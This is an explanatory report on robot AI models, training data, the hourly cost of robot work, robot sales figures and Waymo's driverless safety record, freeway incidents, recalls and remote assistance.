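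Recent robots can still do a lot without touch. π0.7 receives only camera images, joint positions and its prompt, yet it can peel vegetables, fold shirts and work an espresso machine with simple two-fingered grippers. A camera on each wrist provides some of the information a person would get by touch, such as whether cloth is bunching up or a cup is starting to slip. Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand.

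These results count against a strong version of Brooks's claim, that robots can't learn delicate work from images and movements alone. They are weaker evidence about jobs where the camera can't see what the fingers are doing, such as finding a key in a full pocket or starting a nut on a hidden bolt. The woman with numb fingers could still light the match, but more slowly, so robots without touch may be able to do many jobs but remain slow at them.

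### Is there enough robot data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main problem is how little data there is. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing close to that amount:

| Data | Hours | Years, if played without a break |
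|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes, for π0.5 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Robot recordings for Meituan-Robotics-0 | 15,060 | 1.7 |
| Robot recordings for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | more than 100,000 | more than 11 |
| Text for a large language model, by Goldberg's estimate | about 880 million | 100,000 |

The figure for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, comes from Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), and the figure for Xiaomi comes from a paper cited in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot movement, so the table gives only a rough idea of the gap. But remote control can't close the gap, because an operator produces at most one hour of data per hour of work. Recording 880 million hours in a year would take about 440,000 full-time operators.

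Robots may not need that much data, because a VLA starts with what a language model has already learned. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as web images and fixed robot arms. Black and colleagues varied the number of places where mobile robots had collected data, from 3 to 104. Performance on four household jobs generally improved with more places, and with all 104 the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Performance was much worse without the data from other robots.

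Variety can also matter more than quantity. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of its robot data with the most varied tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Adding lower-quality laundry recordings could make the model worse, but labelling each recording for speed and quality let it keep improving. Robots' own failed attempts can therefore become useful training data.

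Goldberg doubts that simulation and video can supply the rest. Simulators have worked well for teaching robots to walk, but they model less accurately how cloth folds or how an object slips between two fingers. A video of someone cooking doesn't record the exact movements or forces of the hands. Developers use both anyway. Nvidia trained its GR00T N1.7 model on large amounts of human and simulated data, and *HWAM* (2026) credits that data with improving the model's performance in new situations and on long tasks. Le Fil Robotique's *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) describes a method that infers three-dimensional movements from changes between video frames, so it can learn from recordings without robot commands.

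Adapting a trained model to a new robot already takes little data. Parada reports that Google's newer On-Device model usually needs fewer than 200 examples, which take a few hours to collect. That is enough only because the model has already learned from many other robots, and its lower success rates on unfamiliar tasks suggest that this earlier training still has gaps. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough for customers to buy, so that the robots can collect data while they work. If Brooks is right, those robots would also need touch sensors, because video doesn't record what a hand feels.

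## Could robots carry these effects into physical work?

Customers will buy robots in large numbers only if an hour of robot work costs less than it is worth to them. Inference is a small part of that cost, so falling inference prices do less for robots than for software.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A buyer can compare a robot with a person using this formula, in which every cost is per hour the robot runs:

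cost of an hour of human-equivalent work = (purchase + maintenance + inference + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a person

A robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours to do what the person does in one, so the buyer pays all the hourly costs twice.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 12,000 hours, or nearly six years of 40-hour weeks. The purchase price comes to $4.17 an hour, and maintenance adds $1.25. The robot calls a model once a second at $0.0004 a call, which is what GPT-5.6 Luna cost per exam question, so inference adds $1.44. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour looks after five robots, which adds $6. The total is $12.86 an hour. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $26.

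| Change to the example | Cost of an hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| No change | $25.71 |
| Inference costs a tenth as much | $23.12 |
| Inference is free | $22.83 |
| The robot costs half as much | $21.55 |
| One supervisor looks after 20 robots | $16.71 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $12.86 |

Even free inference would save only 11%. It can't reduce the price of motors or the cost of replacing a worn gripper.

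Cheaper inference could still lower the cost of supervision indirectly. Suppose the robot made one extra call every second to check its own work. At the original price, this would add $1.44 an hour, so it would pay for itself only if it let the supervisor oversee at least seven robots instead of five. At a tenth of the price, six robots would be enough. A better model might also make the robot faster, which would save more than any price cut.

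Venkatesh Rao thought it was worth spending 25 cents to identify a cheap electronic part. At $26 an hour, 25 cents buys about 35 seconds of robot work, so many of the tiny jobs that cheap inference makes worthwhile on a computer would still be too expensive to give to this robot.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

The purchase price is plausible. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's global association, put the value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024 (Francis, 2025, *Global robot demand in factories ‘doubles over 10 years’*). If the two figures cover the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000, although a factory arm also needs a gripper, safety equipment and someone to set it up. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid, NEO, at $20,000.

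The 12,000 hours are more doubtful. A household that used NEO for an hour a day would get 1,825 hours from it in five years, so the purchase price alone would come to $11 an hour. A robot can also become obsolete before it wears out. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its Figure 02 humanoids had worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, and retired the model. If a $50,000 robot worked only 1,250 hours, its purchase price would come to $40 an hour.

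π0.7, the Physical Intelligence model that controls robot arms, provides a check on the inference estimate. With H100 chips at $2 an hour, 127 milliseconds of computing every half second costs about $0.51 an hour. Generating goal pictures every four seconds would take four chips for 1.25 seconds each time and add $2.50 an hour. The simplest setup, without pictures, would cost about $0.15 an hour. These figures assume that other robots use the chips the rest of the time.

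Supervision costs could be much higher or lower than $6. If each robot needed its own remote operator at $30 an hour, an hour of human-equivalent work would cost about $74. But one supervisor for five robots seems reasonable for a machine like the laundry-folding robot that worked without help 92% of the time. If five such robots needed help at random, two or more would need it at the same time about 5% of the time. With 12 robots, this would happen about a quarter of the time.

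The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If a robot caused one $1 million accident every 100,000 hours, accidents would add $10 an hour, almost seven times as much as inference does.

### Sales, pilots and paid work

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024, and 59% of the new robots went to China. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. These robots do commercial work, but most repeat programmed movements in workspaces that engineers have arranged for them.

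Service robots work outside factory production, in places such as warehouses, hospitals and homes. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives these sales for 2025:

| Type of robot | Units sold in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All professional service robots | almost 250,000 | 24% |
| Transport and logistics | 117,500 | 21% |
| Surgical | 8,400 | 57% |
| Consumer | almost 34.2 million | 37% |
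| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | not given |

The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. They are also counts of machines sold, so they don't measure how many hours the robots worked or how often people had to help.

The International Federation of Robotics describes impressive pilot projects with humanoid robots, but says most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It also finds no strong business case yet, particularly in industry. Figure's robots at BMW loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, by Figure's count, or about 72 an hour. This was real production work, but it was one task at one site, with Figure closely involved. 1X sold its home robot, NEO, with the option of having 1X staff guide it through chores it couldn't do, so early sales aren't evidence that NEO can do housework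 alone.

Warehouse robots are much further along. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of them carry shelves or carts across floors that Amazon has laid out for them, much like the assembly lines in David Autor's account.

### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the best-documented example of AI doing paid physical work among the public. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts of Waymo's growth, Alphabet said in July 2026 that the cars had passed 500,000 rides a week. Waymo built its driving system for this one job, so its history is better evidence of how physical AI spreads than of what cheap language models can do.

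The project began at Google in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited service in Austin from 2024.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and was 48% for rear-end crashes.

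Waymo had to estimate the human rate because people don't report every crash. It raised the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that US officials estimate go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with older data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

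The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two reasons for caution about the IIHS study. Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo also didn't run its cars without a driver on freeways during the study, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's own analysis compares its cars with human crashes on surface streets, so neither analysis shows how safe its cars are on freeways.

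### Closed lanes and hand signals

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere in the US but continued its rides on city streets. It said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

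Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by pausing freeway rides in May and filing a recall in June, which described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It later resumed service. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

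On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Interpreting traffic cones and police hand signals are both fuzzy tasks. Road crews place cones in different patterns, and police officers don't all wave in the same way, but most drivers understand what they mean. Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still misread a scene that a new driver would understand. A low average crash rate is also limited evidence of how the cars handle situations that are rare in the data.

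### What people still do

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker, who looks at the scene and gives advice that the software can reject. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That is one worker for every 43 cars, but many of the cars are parked at any given time. The fleet drove about four million miles a week. At an average of 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 cars would be moving at once, or 23 per worker. If each worker costs $30 an hour, remote help would cost about $1.30 per hour of driving, much less than the $6 in the robot example.

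Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that seven autonomous vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, all refused to disclose this. The report also describes a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Remote staff can introduce errors as well as correct them. The 70 workers also don't include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

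Running a car all day makes expensive hardware affordable. Sacra estimates that a fully equipped Waymo costs $80,000 or more. In February, the average car gave about 19 rides a day. At that pace, an $80,000 car that ran for five years would cost about $2.30 a ride. The fixed costs are much harder to recover. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion investment. At $5 a ride after running costs, Waymo would need 3.2 billion rides to earn that back, which would take more than 120 years at half a million rides a week. Some of the money will buy cars instead of paying for development, but the service would still have to become far larger to recover the rest.

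Waymo's growth has been uneven. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet cited 500,000 weekly rides in both the first and second quarters of 2026. It forecasts 750,000 by the end of the year, below Waymo's target of one million.

### Would other robots take as long?

Waymo needed 11 years to open a public driverless service and was still having trouble with traffic cones after 17 years. Other robots may take less time. A car on a freeway can kill someone if it stops in the wrong place, whereas a laundry robot can usually stop safely and wait for help. A robot company can also start with jobs where the worst likely result is a torn shirt. Waymo also began long before developers could adapt a model that already recognised most household objects.

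Driving is easier in other ways. Roads have standard signs, lane markings and written rules, and a car only has to avoid touching things. A household robot has to handle thousands of kinds of objects, many of them soft or fragile, in rooms that no engineer has arranged. Waymo's cars also travel only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts have pointed out (Quartz, 2026). Mapping kitchens in advance would be less worthwhile than mapping busy streets, because each map would serve one household rather than thousands of rides. A robot can map the kitchen itself, as many vacuum cleaners do, but it would still need to be able to do tasks such as opening a jar.

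Proving that a robot is safe also takes a large fleet. Human drivers on Waymo's streets are in 0.21 crashes causing serious injury per million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless fleet has a lower rate, a company needs about this many miles without a single such crash:

3 ÷ 0.21 = 14 million miles

Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than four weeks in February. A competitor with 30 cars, each driving as much as a Waymo, would need almost seven years, and a single serious crash would make the test longer. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that works near children. If the standard were one serious injury per million hours, a company would have to run its robots for 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working 40 hours a week would take about a year and a half.

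### Why robots might spread quickly

Once a robot has learned to fold shirts well, the company can copy its trained model to every compatible robot it has sold, whereas people have to teach each other. A mistake by one robot can also become training data for the whole fleet. Adapting an existing model to a new robot can take fewer than 200 examples, so a manufacturer may not have to repeat the years of work that went into the first one.

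This could greatly reduce the fixed cost in the entry condition for new products, as general language models did for sorting letters. The IFR expects easier programming and integration to lower deployment costs and open automation to new kinds of customer. Customers can also rent robots instead of buying them, so a small warehouse can try one for a month without risking $50,000. Renting already dominates the US market for transport and logistics robots.

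Hardware is getting cheaper too, and fleets can grow fast once a service works. Waymo's fleet grew by about half, from about 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November.

### Why they might spread slowly

Each robot has to be built, whereas a software company can offer a new model to millions of customers in a day. If sales of full-size humanoids doubled every year from 7,000 in 2025, manufacturers would sell about 7 million in 2035. Ten years of doubling would be extraordinarily fast for a complicated machine, yet the total sold by then would be about 14 million, compared with more than 3 billion workers worldwide.

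Regulators also work more slowly than inference prices fall. California's DMV approved a larger service area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but Waymo couldn't carry passengers there until the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also approved its passenger safety plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) is dated 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. At the average rate Epoch AI found, the cost of achieving a given score on an AI test would have fallen more than sixfold in that time. The delay may be reasonable, since correcting the software after a fatal accident can't undo the accident.

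Many autonomous-car companies give up before they reach customers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have permits to test autonomous cars with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and only Waymo has a permit to deploy them. General Motors' Cruise lost its permits. Humanoid robots face similar obstacles, and the rules for them are less settled. The International Federation of Robotics lists safety standards and high training and maintenance costs among the main barriers.

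Shared software also spreads faults. A human driver who misunderstands traffic cones endangers the people nearby, but Waymo had to recall every car it operates. A business that uses one kind of robot in all its warehouses could likewise have to stop them all at once.

These obstacles are smallest where one company runs many similar buildings and controls who enters them, as with warehouses, which already have more professional service robots than any other setting. Private homes vary the most and would use a robot for the fewest hours, so cheap AI for controlling robots would help least there until the robots themselves also became cheap and needed little supervision.

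### Services that nobody provided before

Most robots on sale do work that people already did. A Waymo ride, for example, mainly replaces a taxi ride. The clearest new service is daily vacuuming, and the robots that do it are among the least intelligent. Few households would pay someone to vacuum every day, but many have a robot that does it. These robots succeed because they are cheap and work without supervision, and because missing a spot does little harm.

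Some proposed services need cheaper transport more than cheaper AI inference. *Prediction Machines* describes a shop that ships goods before customers order them. A delivery robot that cut the cost of collecting an unwanted parcel from $5 to $1 would help that shop far more than free predictions would.

Surgical robots let surgeons make small, precise movements through narrow openings. They extend what a surgeon can do instead of replacing the surgeon. Because a person controls most of these robots, their rapid sales growth is weak evidence about AI.

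Cheap inference matters most when a machine makes many decisions and each physical action costs very little. Carbon Robotics sells farmers a machine that uses cameras to tell weeds from crops and kills the weeds one at a time with lasers. A farmer could hire people to pull weeds, but they couldn't inspect every plant in a large field as fast as the machine does. If such a machine judged 200,000 plants an hour at $0.0004 each, inference would cost $80 an hour, more than all the other costs in the robot example combined. At a hundredth of that price, it would cost 80 cents an hour. Carbon Robotics avoids paying per call by running specialised vision models on the machine.
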